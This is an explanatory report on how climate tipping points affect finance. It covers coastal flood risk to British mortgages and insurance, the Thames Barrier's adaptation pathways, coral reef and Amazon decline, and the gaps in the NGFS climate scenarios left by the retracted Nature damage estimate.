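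The multiplier depends on the coast. A rise of 0.3 m makes floods 20 times as frequent where the scale is 0.10 m, but only 2.7 times as frequent where it is 0.30 m. Places where large storm surges are common tend to have a larger scale and therefore a smaller multiplier. On hurricane coasts the tail is often fatter than a Gumbel curve's, so the frequency of the rarest floods increases less than the formula implies. The formula gives the odds of water reaching a certain height but not the resulting loss, which a good sea wall keeps near zero until the water overtops it.

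### From the premium to the mortgage

For the house described earlier, with a 1% yearly chance of a £50,000 flood, a 0.3 m rise in sea level increases the expected loss from £500 a year to about £3,600, not counting the extra damage from deeper floods. An insurer that raises the premium in step with the risk can stay profitable, but the owner is worse off by about £3,100 a year.

The next buyer will have to pay that premium too. At a discount rate of 5%, an extra £3,100 a year for ever is equivalent to about £62,000 today. A £300,000 house would then sell for about £238,000, so an owner who has just borrowed £270,000 to buy it owes about £32,000 more than it is worth. The loan is no longer fully secured, even though there has been no flood. Lenders normally require buildings insurance, so if insurers withdraw, most buyers cannot borrow and the price falls further.

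By the same arithmetic, prices may barely move in advance. If the higher premium is 40 years away, the £62,000 is worth only about £9,000 today, or 3% of the price. Premiums would rise gradually before then, so a well-informed buyer should ask for somewhat more than 3% off, but a small discount does not prove that buyers are ignoring sea-level rise.

Evidence is mixed on whether American house prices already reflect the risk. Asaf Bernstein, Matthew Gustafson and Ryan Lewis found in 2019 that homes exposed to sea-level rise sold for about 7% less than similar homes at the same distance from the beach. Justin Murfin and Matthew Spiegel compared places where the land is sinking with places where it is rising, and in 2020 reported little effect on prices. Jesse Gourevitch and colleagues estimated in 2023 that American homes at risk of flooding were overvalued by $121–237 billion, depending on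 the discount rate. More recent work by Benjamin Keys and Philip Mulder suggests that rising insurance premiums have begun to lower prices in the areas most exposed to disasters. Their work covers hurricanes and wildfires, so it shows how premiums affect house prices but does not isolate the effect of sea-level rise.

In Britain, a subsidy keeps home insurance premiums from fully reflecting flood risk. Flood Re, a scheme that insurers fund through a levy, lets them pass on the flood risk of older homes at a capped price. The scheme ends in 2039, but a 25-year mortgage taken out in 2026 runs until 2051, and no insurer has quoted premiums for the 12 years in between. Palmer and colleagues cite an estimate of 544,000 homes in England's coastal floodplain. Even with defences, about a tenth of the properties there are exposed to floods more often than once in 75 years.

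Standard British home insurance does not usually cover erosion, which destroys the land itself. The Environment Agency, which oversees flood defence in England, estimates in *Time to adapt* (2026) that about 3,500 homes in England will be at risk by 2055 even with today's defences. Without the long-term measures in local shoreline plans, the number could reach 32,800. Unless the government helps, owners who lose their homes still owe any remaining mortgage.

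Public budgets thus take on part of the loss through defences, compensation and lost tax revenue. Defending a coast is often cheaper than abandoning it, but the cost is large and growing. The Environment Agency estimates that flood defences along the Thames to 2100 will cost £16.2 billion, 50% more than its 2012 estimate, according to Rosanes in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*. NGFS scenarios leave out sea-level rise, so a finance ministry can't use them to estimate such costs.

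### The British coast to 2300

In a July 2026 study in *Nature Communications*, Palmer and colleagues examined what happens when coastal defence stops being practical. They used storylines, which are physically consistent accounts of possible courses of events, with no probabilities assigned. For each storyline, they simulated a 1-in-200-year coastal flood in 2100, 2200 and 2300, using a model that tracks how water flows across the land. Simpler "bathtub" models assume that all land below the water level floods, even where water cannot reach it.

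| Storyline | Emissions | Ice sheets | UK sea-level rise by 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Weak response | 0.1–0.7 m in the four capitals |
| B | Close to current pledges | Moderate response | 1.2–1.8 m |
| C | Very high | Strong response | 3.5–4.5 m |
| H1 | Very high | Instability in Greenland and Antarctica | 8.5–9.5 m |
| H2 | Very high | Runaway instability in Antarctica | 16.5–17.5 m |

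The storylines differ surprisingly little at 2100, when each exposes at least half a million more people than today, an increase of about 25%. By 2300, storyline B exposes an extra 1.7 million people and storyline H2 an extra 13 million. Cutting emissions in line with the Paris Agreement could spare up to a million of the people exposed in storyline B. A plan that stops at 2100 would miss almost all of the difference between the storylines.

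The figures count people in places that would flood without defences and use today's population throughout, so they are not forecasts of how many people will be flooded. To find out where defences might fail, Palmer and colleagues compared the simulated water levels with the height of England's existing walls. In storyline B, water rises at least a metre above fewer than 1% of the walls in 2100 and 35% in 2300. In H2, it rises that far above 10% in 2100 and almost 100% by 2200.

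Palmer and colleagues infer from this that several metres of rise would probably require moving settlements and infrastructure away from most of the coast. They did not model relocation, its cost or when it would become cheaper than building higher walls, so their evidence for large-scale relocation is strong for a rise of many metres but thin for storyline B, where the country would have two centuries to strengthen its defences. Mortgages and insurance will be affected earlier, in particular places. By one estimate, current "hold the line" policies will come under strain along roughly 30% of England's shoreline, affecting 120,000–160,000 properties by the 2050s.

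### How London planned for a rise the projections left out

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, opened in 1984. Its designers expected it to last until 2030. In 2002 the Environment Agency began the Thames Estuary 2100 project to decide what should follow it. A new barrier would cost billions of pounds and take decades to build, and the climate projections of the time left out the rapid flow of ice into the sea.

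Reeder, who worked on the project at the Environment Agency, and Ranger describe how it dealt with this gap in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*. Experts estimated the largest plausible contribution from every known source and arrived at an increase of 4.2 m in extreme water levels by 2100, including the effects of both sea-level rise and stronger storm surges. They called this scenario High++. The most likely increase was 0.9 m. The planners used High++ to check that London could still adapt after the early steps if water levels rose that much. No one gave the scenario a probability or proposed building for it immediately.

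They began with the defences and worked out the water level at which each would stop being good enough. Then they listed what could replace or improve it. One of the resulting paths keeps the existing barrier for as long as possible:

| Increase in extreme water level | Action |
|---|---|
| 0.2–0.3 m | Raise smaller defences around the estuary |
| 0.6–0.7 m | Rotate the barrier's gates further than originally intended, and restore high walls upstream |
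| 0.8–0.9 m | Improve the barrier and raise defences downstream |
| About 2.3 m | This path reaches its limit |

Other paths include storing floodwater on marshes or building a new barrier downstream. For High++, the planners kept open the option of a barrage, which would shut out the tide permanently. They also concluded that with 5 m of mean sea-level rise it would be difficult to protect London in its present form, and some retreat might be necessary. Palmer and colleagues find that sea-level rise at London reaches 5 m between about 2150 and 2200 in storylines H1 and H2.

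The paths share their early steps until the water has risen by more than 50 cm, so the planners could postpone the expensive choice. They set a decision point for each option by taking the water level at which London would need it and subtracting the rise expected during construction. If a new barrier must be ready at 0.9 m and takes 30 years to build, the decision is due at 0.6 m if the sea is rising by 10 mm a year, or at 0.45 m if it is rising by 15 mm a year. Ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and the number of barrier closures, show whether to bring a decision forward or delay it.

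High++ changed the ranking of the long-term options but not the immediate decisions. In the cost-benefit analysis, which assumed the central scenario of 0.9 m, even doing the minimum returned £88 in benefits for each £1 spent. When further research lowered High++ to 2.7 m, the near-term recommendations stayed the same, although PreventionWeb reports that a barrage became unlikely to be needed this century.

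London could wait at little risk because the barrier already protected the centre against a storm tide with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. Many places lack that advantage. A town whose walls are already too low cannot gain 40 years to learn more by raising them slightly. The method also depends on enough warning, because if ice loss accelerated sharply after a decision point, the water could reach the next threshold before construction was finished.

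The plan has changed considerably since it was published in 2012. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a ten-year monitoring review, found that sea-level rise had accelerated and that homes in the area were worth £321 billion, 61% more than before. It also found that the barrier limits how long London can wait, because engineers need time between closures to maintain it. The agency therefore wants to keep closures to an average of 50 a year. Higher walls upstream reduce the number of closures by letting more high tides pass with the gates open.

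In 2023 the Environment Agency therefore moved the deadline for raising those walls from 2065 to 2050, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. It also moved the choice of a long-term option from 2050 to 2040, so that the option could be working by 2070. The two options favoured in 2012 had lost some of their advantage, so the agency kept all the options open, including flood storage, which the original project had rejected. For the review, the agency used the highest rate of sea-level rise in the 2018 national projections. Palmer and colleagues point out that those projections still leave out ice-sheet instability, although separate British guidance gives 1.9 m as a credible maximum for mean sea level in 2100.

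The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* currently lists seven options. Four have similar balances of costs and benefits. The other three add locks and a second set of gates, which the agency cannot justify on current projections but expects to need by 2120. Until it chooses, the agency has to secure land for all seven options. On some marshes in the outer estuary, it will maintain the defences but accept more frequent flooding because few properties would benefit from higher walls.

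In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior agency officials now think the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, at a cost of at least £20 billion. Rosanes attributes this to faster wear, because the gates have closed more often than expected. Construction could take up to 30 years, so a replacement needed in 2055 might have required a decision in 2025. The published plan still allows until 2040 to decide.

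## Coral reefs and the Amazon

Coral reefs reduce flooding on many tropical coasts, much as sea walls do. They are also the tipping element most likely to fail within the life of a loan, because their threshold is low and they respond quickly. The Amazon would change more slowly, but deforestation is bringing its threshold closer. In both cases, a few countries would bear most of the loss.

### Have reefs already tipped?

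Corals get sugar from algae that live in their tissue. When the water gets too hot, they expel the algae and turn white, which biologists call bleaching. If the heat lasts, they starve.

The University of Exeter report concluded in October 2025 that warm-water reefs are passing their threshold, which it puts at 1.2 °C of warming (range 1.0–1.5 °C). Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies*, a summary of the report, gives a probability above 99% that reefs will tip even if warming stabilises at 1.5 °C. This follows from the range, because 1.5 °C of warming would reach any threshold within it.

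Warming had already passed 1.2 °C when the previous report came out in 2023. McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025) write in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* that a global bleaching event in 2023–25 exposed more than 80% of reefs to dangerous heat, and that warming exceeded 1.5 °C in 2024. They have since become more confident that long-term warming will reach 1.5 °C within a decade.

Surveys show that living coral has declined less than the word "tipping" suggests. The Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network (GCRMN) combined 21.1 million observations from 124 countries and territories. According to GCRMN's *Marine heatwaves are closing the window for coral reef recovery* (2026), average hard coral cover fell from 30.2% of the surveyed reef area in 1980–2009 to 27.3% in 2020–24, a relative fall of about 9.5%. GCRMN's *Status of Coral Reefs of the World* reports long-term decline in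 four of ten regions, no net change in four and an increase in two. It also reports that the cover of seaweed, which can take over a reef when coral dies, remains low globally.

The decline in coral cover looks milder than it is because of the starting point used. According to Vogt-Vincent (2026) in *Expert Comment*, overfishing, pollution, disease and physical damage had already halved coral cover by the late 20th century.

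How much coral survives this century depends heavily on how far reefs recover between heatwaves. Each of the four global bleaching events since 1998 removed 6.5–9.9% of the world's coral, and cover rose by about 6% in 2017–19, after the third. As a rough illustration, suppose 13 more events strike by 2100, one every five or six years, and each removes 8%. The world would lose 28% of today's coral if cover rose by 6% after each event, and two-thirds if it did not recover at all.

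The current El Niño is shortening the time reefs have to recover between heatwaves. GCRMN's lead author expects many reefs that suffered in 2024 to have had little more than a year before the next heatwave. *Super El Niño could bleach Pacific coral reefs* (Ilanko, 2026) reports that the WMO is forecasting marine heatwaves across the Pacific.

### Can corals adapt?

Noam Vogt-Vincent, an earth scientist at Oxford, objects to the way researchers usually project coral deaths. They measure heat stress in degree heating weeks, multiplying the degrees above the historical average for the warmest month by the number of weeks the heat lasts. If that average is 28 °C, four weeks at 29 °C count as four degree heating weeks. Even if warming is limited to 2 °C, climate models project at least eight degree heating weeks almost every year by the end of the century.

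This calculation assumes that corals never adapt. If their tolerance rose by half a degree, the same four weeks at 29 °C would cause half the stress. Vogt-Vincent notes that today's corals survive heat that killed many corals fifty years ago. Using ecological models that include evolution, he and his colleagues found that reefs could start to recover after 2050 if warming stays within 2 °C.

Peter Mumby, a reef scientist at the University of Queensland, also thinks some reefs could remain viable at 2 °C, according to *Planet’s first catastrophic climate tipping point reached, report says*, a Guardian article reposted on e-mc2.gr. He worries that people will give up on reefs if they think the reefs can't be saved. In *Global coral reef collapse is not inevitable*, Vogt-Vincent, McManus and Toonen (2026) add that overconfident predictions damage trust in scientists.

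Corals could adapt and still suffer enormous losses. *Global coral genomic vulnerability explains recent reef losses* used 595 samples of *Acropora*, a widespread group of corals, to project where heat-adapted types will spread. The projected spread continues until at least 2040, but entire populations without the right genes would probably die during that time. The survivors would then have less genetic diversity to help them adapt to later, hotter decades.

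The critics have a good case that irreversible global collapse is unproven. But they too expect severe decline under current policies, so planners can take little reassurance from them about the next 30 years. Both sides are especially worried about the Caribbean. The Exeter report describes its reefs as pushed towards collapse, and Vogt-Vincent considers the outlook worse for the Atlantic, which includes the Caribbean, than for the Indian and Pacific oceans.

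### What the top metre of a reef is worth

A wave breaks when its height reaches roughly 80% of the water depth. If a reef lies 1 m below the surface, waves taller than about 0.8 m break on it and lose much of their energy before they reach the shore. If the reef loses its top metre, waves of up to about 1.6 m can cross without breaking. Wave energy rises with the square of height, so a 1.6 m wave carries four times as much energy as a 0.8 m wave. A flattened reef also slows the water less than a rough one because it creates less friction.

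In *The global flood protection savings provided by coral reefs*, Beck, Losada and colleagues (2018) estimated what this protection is worth. They took profiles every 2 km along 71,000 km of coast and simulated storms that occur on average once every 10, 25, 50 or 100 years. They repeated the simulations with reefs 1 m lower and smoother, and compared the damage to buildings and other property.

With the lower reefs, expected flood damage more than doubles, rising by over $4 billion a year. Damage from a 100-year storm rises by 91%, to $272 billion, and damage from a 25-year storm rises by 141%. Reef loss would therefore affect routine claims as well as the capital an insurer holds for extreme years.

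| Country | Flood damage avoided, $ million a year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 639 | 0.04% |
| Philippines | 590 | 0.13% |
| Malaysia | 452 | 0.09% |
| Cuba | 401 | 0.25% |
| Jamaica | 46 | 0.14% |
| Belize | 9 | 0.37% |

Four of the five economies most dependent on reef protection relative to GDP are in the Caribbean, and the fifth, the Bahamas, is next to it. The Cayman Islands are the most dependent, at 0.98% of GDP. Reefs in this region also have the worst prospects.

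These estimates cover the loss of only the top metre of reef, so losing more than that would cost more. They are also uncertain because global data on land height and water depth near the shore are poor. GCRMN gives a much larger figure of $109 billion a year, but that is the amount of GDP that reefs protect from flooding, and a flood would not wipe out most of it.

Reefs also support fishing and tourism. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that losing reefs would cause several billion dollars of economic damage a year, not counting the loss of species. Tourism income could fall soon after a reef bleaches, because visitors come to see living coral. Flood protection should last longer, because a dead reef still breaks waves until its skeleton wears away.

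Nobody knows how long that takes. In *The future remains bleak for corals*, Cornwall and Timmerman (2026) found that even under low to moderate emissions, reefs would erode faster than they grow unless corals gain heat tolerance. Restoring reefs with heat-tolerant corals could also preserve growth, but only if it covered half the world's reefs, which they think unlikely. In the central Red Sea, *Taxon‐Specific Loss in Scleractinian Living Coral Area Following a Bleaching Event* has already linked coral deaths in the 2023 heat to a decline in the reef's structure.

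In Beck and colleagues' high-emissions case for 2100, a 100-year storm floods 64% more land because of sea-level rise alone, and 116% more if a metre of reef is also lost.

An insurer can miss this risk even if its prices have been accurate for decades. Past claims already reflect the reef's protection, so a catastrophe model fitted to those claims assumes that the reef will remain. Property owners may not notice the danger either. *Coastal business perception of coral value and payment for coral restoration*, a study of Hawaiian businesses, found that losing the top metre of reef would worsen flooding at 114 of 259 sites in a ten-year storm. Owners at those sites were no more likely than owners at the other sites to think coral loss threatened their buildings.

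### Insuring the reef itself

The first insurance policy on a coral reef covers part of the coast of Quintana Roo, the Mexican state that includes Cancún. It is a parametric policy, which pays a pre-agreed amount when a measurement, in this case the wind speed of a hurricane near the reef, passes a threshold. Nobody has to assess the damage first, so the money arrives quickly. It pays for crews to clear debris and reattach broken coral before the fragments die.

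The weakness of any parametric policy is that the measurement may not match the damage. A slow storm with large waves could break a lot of coral without reaching the wind speed that triggers a payment, and a faster storm could trigger a payment even if it did little harm.

Heat is harder to insure against, and a marine heatwave doesn't trigger a wind policy. An insurer could write a policy that pays when heat stress reaches eight degree heating weeks, but the price would soon become prohibitive. If the policy pays $1 million each time, its expected annual cost is $50,000 when heat stress reaches that level once in 20 years, but $900,000 when it does so nine years in ten. With the insurer's expenses and profit added, the premium could then exceed the payout.

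Even if insurance were cheap, a payout could not restore a reef killed by heat, because new coral of the same kind would have to grow in the same hot water. The money would do more good replacing the income of fishers and tourism workers or helping to pay for a sea wall.

### How clearing and warming dry the Amazon

Much of the rain that falls on the Amazon evaporates from the soil or passes through the trees back into the air. The wind carries this moisture further into the forest, where it falls again. When people clear one area, less water returns to the air and the areas downwind get less rain. *Quantification of the cascading tipping probability from the AMOC to the Amazon* (Jacques-Dumas and Dijkstra, 2026) describes how this drying can spread from region to region.

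A hypothetical example shows how much clearing forest can reduce rainfall downwind. Moist air crosses five blocks of land, and 40% of its moisture falls as rain in each. Forest returns three-quarters of that rain to the air, while pasture returns a quarter. The air therefore keeps 90% of its moisture after crossing a forest block and 70% after crossing a pasture block. If ranchers turn the first two blocks into pasture, rainfall in the other three, which are still forested, drops by about 40%.

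Warming adds to the stress because hotter air draws more water from soil and leaves. Dry forest burns more easily, and burned areas return less water to the air. Parts of the forest could then settle into a state with about as few trees as a savanna, or none.

This is partly why the Exeter report's threshold of 1.5–2 °C, which allows for clearing, is so far below the NGFS note's 3.5 °C for warming alone. Brazil and its neighbours can't control global warming on their own, but they can keep the threshold from falling by protecting the forest. Global Tipping Points finds that most carbon losses from degradation occur in public forests that governments have not assigned to any use, and that Indigenous territories and protected areas keep their carbon much better.

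The forest may also be more stable in some places than in others. In Jacques-Dumas and Dijkstra's simple model, northwestern Brazil is very unlikely to lose its rainforest within 200 years, and loses it only after an AMOC collapse dries the region. But they studied only collapses triggered by random variation, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of continued warming and clearing.

### What losing the forest would cost

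Schleussner and colleagues put the cost to Latin American economies at several hundred billion to several trillion dollars, citing a 2021 working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank and a 2018 study by David Lapola and colleagues. Their note doesn't give the period over which the loss occurs or how much it discounts later losses, and a planner needs both. A $1 trillion loss spread evenly over 30 years is $33 billion a year, or about 0.5% of a regional economy of $7 trillion, compared with 1.4% a year if the loss is spread over ten years.

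A model that counts only carbon gives a very different result. In META, the dying forest releases 50 billion tonnes of carbon, or 183 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which would warm the world by about 0.08 °C. With DICE-2023's damage function, going from 2.5 °C to 2.58 °C costs 0.14% of world output, or $140 billion a year in a $100 trillion economy. If Brazil, Germany and every other country lose the same percentage of their income, Latin America, which produces about 7% of world output, would lose only about $10 billion a year.

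The effect on the social cost of carbon (SCC), 0.1% in META, looks even smaller because the SCC measures the damage from one extra tonne of emissions, which barely changes the chance of losing the forest. A finance ministry that read the 0.1% as the cost of Amazon dieback would badly underestimate that cost.

Both calculations leave out the effects of reduced rainfall. Farms downwind would produce less, and farmers who need a long wet season to grow two crops a year might manage only one. Rivers would carry less water to hydroelectric dams, so power companies would have to burn more fuel or ration electricity. These losses would tend to occur in the same dry years.

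They would also affect government debt. Suppose a country owes 80% of its GDP, its economy grows by 6% a year including inflation, and it pays 6% interest. If taxes cover all its spending except interest, the debt stays at 80% of GDP. If drought then lowers growth to 5% and worried lenders demand 7%, the debt reaches 117% of GDP after 20 years, even if the government spends nothing extra on drought relief. In practice, tax revenue would probably fall too, and the debt would rise faster.

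### Small for the world, ruinous for one country

The extra flood damage from lower reefs, $4 billion a year, is 0.004% of a $100 trillion world economy, too small to notice in a global model. For the Cayman Islands, the equivalent is nearly 1% of GDP a year on average, but the loss in a single year could be much larger. If the whole loss came in one storm every 25 years, each storm would cost about a quarter of a year's GDP.

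Insurers face the same concentration problem. Suppose a local insurer has $100 million of capital and sells all its policies on one reef-lined coast, where a 100-year storm would cost it $80 million. If the reef loses its top metre and the loss rises by 91%, as in Beck and colleagues' global estimate, the same storm costs $153 million and the insurer fails. A global reinsurer could easily cover the extra $73 million, but it would probably charge the local insurer more the following year.

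Schleussner and colleagues recognise that the usual reason for leaving tipping points out of the NGFS scenarios, that the damage comes too late, does not apply to reefs. They think adding the effects of reef loss on the marine economy would matter most for countries near the equator. The scenarios would need to show these countries' losses individually and by year, because a global average would hide them.

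## The central banks' climate scenarios and the retracted damage estimate

Central banks and financial supervisors launched the NGFS at a Paris summit in December 2017. *NGFS widens nature risk research as central banks grapple with biodiversity threats* (De Meulemeester, 2026) reports that it has 150 member central banks. Its long-term scenarios describe how emissions, temperatures and national economies might develop up to 2100. According to Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*, regulators and financial firms use them in climate stress tests, which check whether a bank or insurer could withstand a given set of losses. Because so many institutions use the same numbers, an omission or mistake in the scenarios can affect all of them at once.

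### How the scenarios turn policies into losses

The NGFS published Phase V, its fifth set of long-term scenarios, in November 2024. It contains seven scenarios. In Current Policies, governments carry out only the climate policies they had put into law by March 2024. In Net Zero 2050, the world cuts its net emissions to zero by 2050. The other five vary the timing and strength of climate policy or the demand for energy.

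*Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V* (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025) explains how the scenarios combine several models. All seven scenarios start from the same projection, in which world output grows from $112 trillion in 2015 to $281 trillion by mid-century and $641 trillion by 2100. Three IAMs then calculate energy use, land use and emissions under each set of policies. These IAMs represent power stations and fuels in far more detail than DICE does. A simple climate model converts the emissions into global temperature, and a damage function converts the change in climate into lost output for each country. Finally, the macroeconomic model NiGEM estimates the wider effects on each economy.

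Two simplifications in this chain matter for tipping points. In all but one set of runs, climate damage has no effect on energy use or emissions, so an economy that has lost a seventh of its output still burns as much fuel as before. NiGEM also treats the losses from the damage function as local and holds trade and monetary policy effects fixed. If an AMOC collapse ruined harvests in Britain, India and West Africa in the same year, the model would include three separate losses but not the jump in world food prices.

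### What the scenarios leave out

In its overview of Phase V, the NGFS (2024) says the scenarios omit tipping points, migration, the loss of nature and simultaneous crises, any of which could make the true losses larger. They also omit long-term adaptation, which would make the losses smaller. Sea-level rise is missing too, as Schleussner and colleagues acknowledge in their note on tipping points. The NGFS had already acknowledged the absence of tipping points when it presented its fourth set of scenarios, according to IPE, a magazine for pension investors.

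The scenarios do include extreme weather, which the NGFS models separately from gradual warming, but they cover only part of the damage.

| Hazard | What the NGFS counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Drought | Crop losses from extreme, long-lasting drought | Losses from milder droughts |
| Heat | People exposed to dangerous humid heat | Changes in where people live since 2005 |
| Tropical cyclones | Wind damage | Damage from rain, and storm surge except indirectly |
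| Floods | Damage from rivers | Coastal flooding |

These estimates cover only three of the seven scenarios, and the NGFS did not update them for Phase V. Its public database of climate impacts also leaves out winter storms, which an AMOC collapse would probably make more frequent. A bank with mortgages on the English coast would therefore find almost nothing in the scenarios about the main physical threat to its loans.

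### The new damage function

The first NGFS scenarios used three damage functions to show a range of possible losses. From the second set onwards, the NGFS used only one, partly because the results already varied widely between climate projections and between IAMs. This made the scenarios easier to use but left the estimated losses dependent on a single study.

Phase V based its damage function on *The economic commitment of climate change*, which Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published in *Nature* in April 2024. The previous damage function had used only average temperature. Kotz and colleagues added rainfall and day-to-day swings in temperature, and used data for regions within countries. They also allowed a change in climate to affect growth for up to ten years.

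With the new function, the projected loss of world output in 2050, compared with a world without climate change, rose from 5% to 15% under Current Policies and from 2% to 7% under Net Zero 2050. A 15% loss would reduce output from $281 trillion to $239 trillion, still more than twice the 2015 level.

These figures understate the change. In earlier sets, the NGFS had used pessimistic assumptions because it thought the old function underestimated losses. For Phase V it switched to median assumptions, which on their own would have lowered the estimate.

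Most of the increase came from the longer-lasting effects. Suppose a permanent rise in temperature lowers a country's growth by 0.5 percentage points in the year it occurs. If growth then returns to normal, the country stays 0.5% poorer than it would have been. If the effect continues for ten more years, the country ends up 5.4% poorer. If it never ends, the loss reaches 22% after 50 years and keeps growing. Changing only the assumed number of years can therefore multiply the estimated damage, and a few decades of data provide little guidance on which number is right.

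### Uzbekistan and the retraction

In August 2025, *Nature* published two critiques. In the first, Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang traced much of the result to faulty data for Uzbekistan. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the figures for 1995–1999 came from a different source than the later ones and had been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates adjusted for price differences. This created a large, false jump in Uzbek output between 1999 and 2000.

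One small country could have such influence because a standard regression minimises squared errors, so an observation ten times as far from the fitted line as the others counts a hundred times as much. According to Retraction Watch (2025), the original study implied a loss of 62% of world output by 2100, roughly three times the loss estimated in similar earlier studies. Without Uzbekistan, the estimate was close to those earlier ones.

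Christof Schötz, who also works at PIK, wrote the second critique. He argued that the study treated neighbouring regions as more independent than they are. A recession or drought that hits a whole country lowers growth in all its regions together, so the regions are not separate pieces of evidence. If the correlation between each pair is 0.5, sixteen regions provide about as much information about an average as two independent regions would. Schötz found that the results were no longer statistically significant once he properly corrected for this correlation.

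Kotz and colleagues accepted most of the criticism and posted a revised analysis. The table combines figures from PIK's questions and answers, its *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) and an Associated Press report in The Independent.

| Mid-century estimate | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of income | 19% | 17% |
| Likely range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
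| Yearly damage, in 2005 international dollars | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damage compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C | 6 times | 5 times |
| Chance that damage costs more than building resilience | 99% | 91% |

The average income loss weights each region by population, so it isn't a share of world output like the NGFS's 15%. The damage in dollars fell further, by 16%, because the revised analysis puts more of the loss in poor regions.

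The fall from 19% to 17% does not show that the Uzbek error was harmless, because when Kotz and colleagues corrected the data, they also dropped growth rates that combined two data sources and added a control for long-term trends. The published comparison does not separate the effects of these changes. The wider range is more informative because its lower end nearly halved. Even that range may be too narrow. The revision allows for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart, but Schötz told Retraction Watch that it still leaves out strong correlations between more distant regions in the same economic zone. Kotz and colleagues replied that the correlations weaken with distance.

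The authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, after *Nature* decided that the changes were too substantial for a correction. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they took full responsibility for the original error and said they would submit a new version for peer review. Early in 2026, the EDHEC Climate Institute, a research centre at a French business school, expected the process to take some time.

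### What users of Phase V can still rely on

The NGFS first told users that the revision had "limited impacts on results". On the day of the retraction, it issued a more cautious statement describing both critiques (NGFS, 2025). It told users to take the retraction into account when interpreting Phase V, but did not withdraw the scenarios.

The retraction affects every Phase V figure that uses the new damage function, including NiGEM's estimates of physical losses and of physical and policy costs combined. It does not affect the emissions paths, the costs of climate policy alone or the older estimates for extreme weather. A bank can still use Phase V if it only wants to know how a carbon price of about $300 a tonne in 2035 would affect its borrowers.

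A bank that needs an estimate of physical losses has a harder choice. If the NGFS's 15% fell in proportion to the revised dollar damage, it would be about 13%. If Bearpark and colleagues are right that the sound part of the data supports only the earlier, lower estimates, the loss would be closer to the 5% in Phase IV. Until a new version passes peer review, it makes sense to test both, because a bank can find out that it is safe at 5% but not at 13% without knowing which is more likely.

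In November 2025, the NGFS (2025) announced that Phase VI would follow in 2026 with new data and modelling. It has since promised a different method for estimating physical losses and set up an independent scientific committee to advise on the scenarios. It also made physical risk a priority in its strategy for 2026–27. As of late October 2026, the NGFS website's publications list included no new long-term scenarios, which the network had planned to release at the end of the year.

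### The wider dispute over weather and growth

The retraction did not settle whether estimates of this size are plausible. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* argues that they are, because its own projections, which use different data, give losses of a similar order. It also describes a further criticism that Hopper published through the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks. Hopper thinks Kotz and colleagues exaggerated the damage by adding up effects over too many years, an objection that correcting the Uzbek data does not answer.

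Economists who estimate damage in this way usually start from an equation like this one:

growth = effect of weather + country effect + year effect + error

The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as Norway and Nigeria. The year effect removes anything that affects all countries at once, such as a financial crisis. The weather term then measures whether a country grows more slowly in years that are unusually hot for it. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) explains that these studies get their evidence from ordinary yearly fluctuations in temperature and rainfall.

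In the study by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel that META uses, warming changes a country's growth rate. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) puts the most productive annual average temperature at about 13 °C. Nath and colleagues take an intermediate position, in which growth falls for some years and then recovers. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig used global temperature instead of each country's own, and their estimates imply a social cost of carbon above $1,000 a tonne, compared with $66 in the baseline run of DICE-2023.

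*When Forecasts Meet Reality* (Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, tested nine damage functions against recent history. The IMF's growth forecasts take almost no account of climate change, so if a damage function is right, subtracting its estimated losses should bring the forecasts closer to what happened. The test used five-year forecasts from 2010 to 2014, which missed actual output per person by an average of 6.25% of its starting level.

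| Adjustment to the IMF forecast | Reduction in average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Howard and Sterner | 0.36 |
| Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2022 version | 0.17 |
| Kalkuhl and Wenz (used in NGFS Phase IV) | 0.10 |
| DICE-2023 | 0.06 |
| Burke, Hsiang and Miguel | 0.04 |
| Bilal and Känzig | −0.25 |
| Removing the IMF's average optimism, with no climate damage | 0.56 |

The last row is a reason to be wary of the others. IMF forecasts have been too optimistic since the 1970s, long before warming could explain the error. A damage function that predicts losses everywhere therefore improves the forecasts even if the predicted losses have nothing to do with the climate. Emmerling and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from correcting the world average, and little from predicting which countries would do worse.

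The test gives better evidence against very large short-term losses. Bilal and Känzig's function predicted sharp falls in income between 2014 and 2019 in several countries, including Canada, Japan and Egypt. Falls that large would have been obvious, and they didn't happen. But the world warmed by only about 0.2 °C over the test period and, as Emmerling and colleagues acknowledge, a function that fails over five years could still be accurate over the long run.

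### Why a bigger estimate still leaves out tipping

In two hypothetical worlds, each degree of warming reduces output by 2%, but in one of them output falls by another 20% when warming passes 2 °C. Economists who collect data at 1.4 °C will see the same data in both worlds, so no statistical method can distinguish them.

All the weather-based estimates have this limitation. Ju and colleagues state that such functions capture only effects that occurred in the countries and years studied, so they miss extremes beyond past experience. No large ice sheet or ocean circulation collapsed in those years. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that an AMOC collapse could cool parts of western Europe by more than 3 °C a decade. In a typical year, Britain's average temperature is within about 1 °C of the recent average.

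More data of the same kind might not help, even if they included a tipping event. If the event harmed every country in the same year, the year effect would absorb the shared part of the loss, and the equation would attribute none of that part to the climate. Bilal and Känzig avoid this problem by using global temperature, but their data also include only the small temperature changes of the past.

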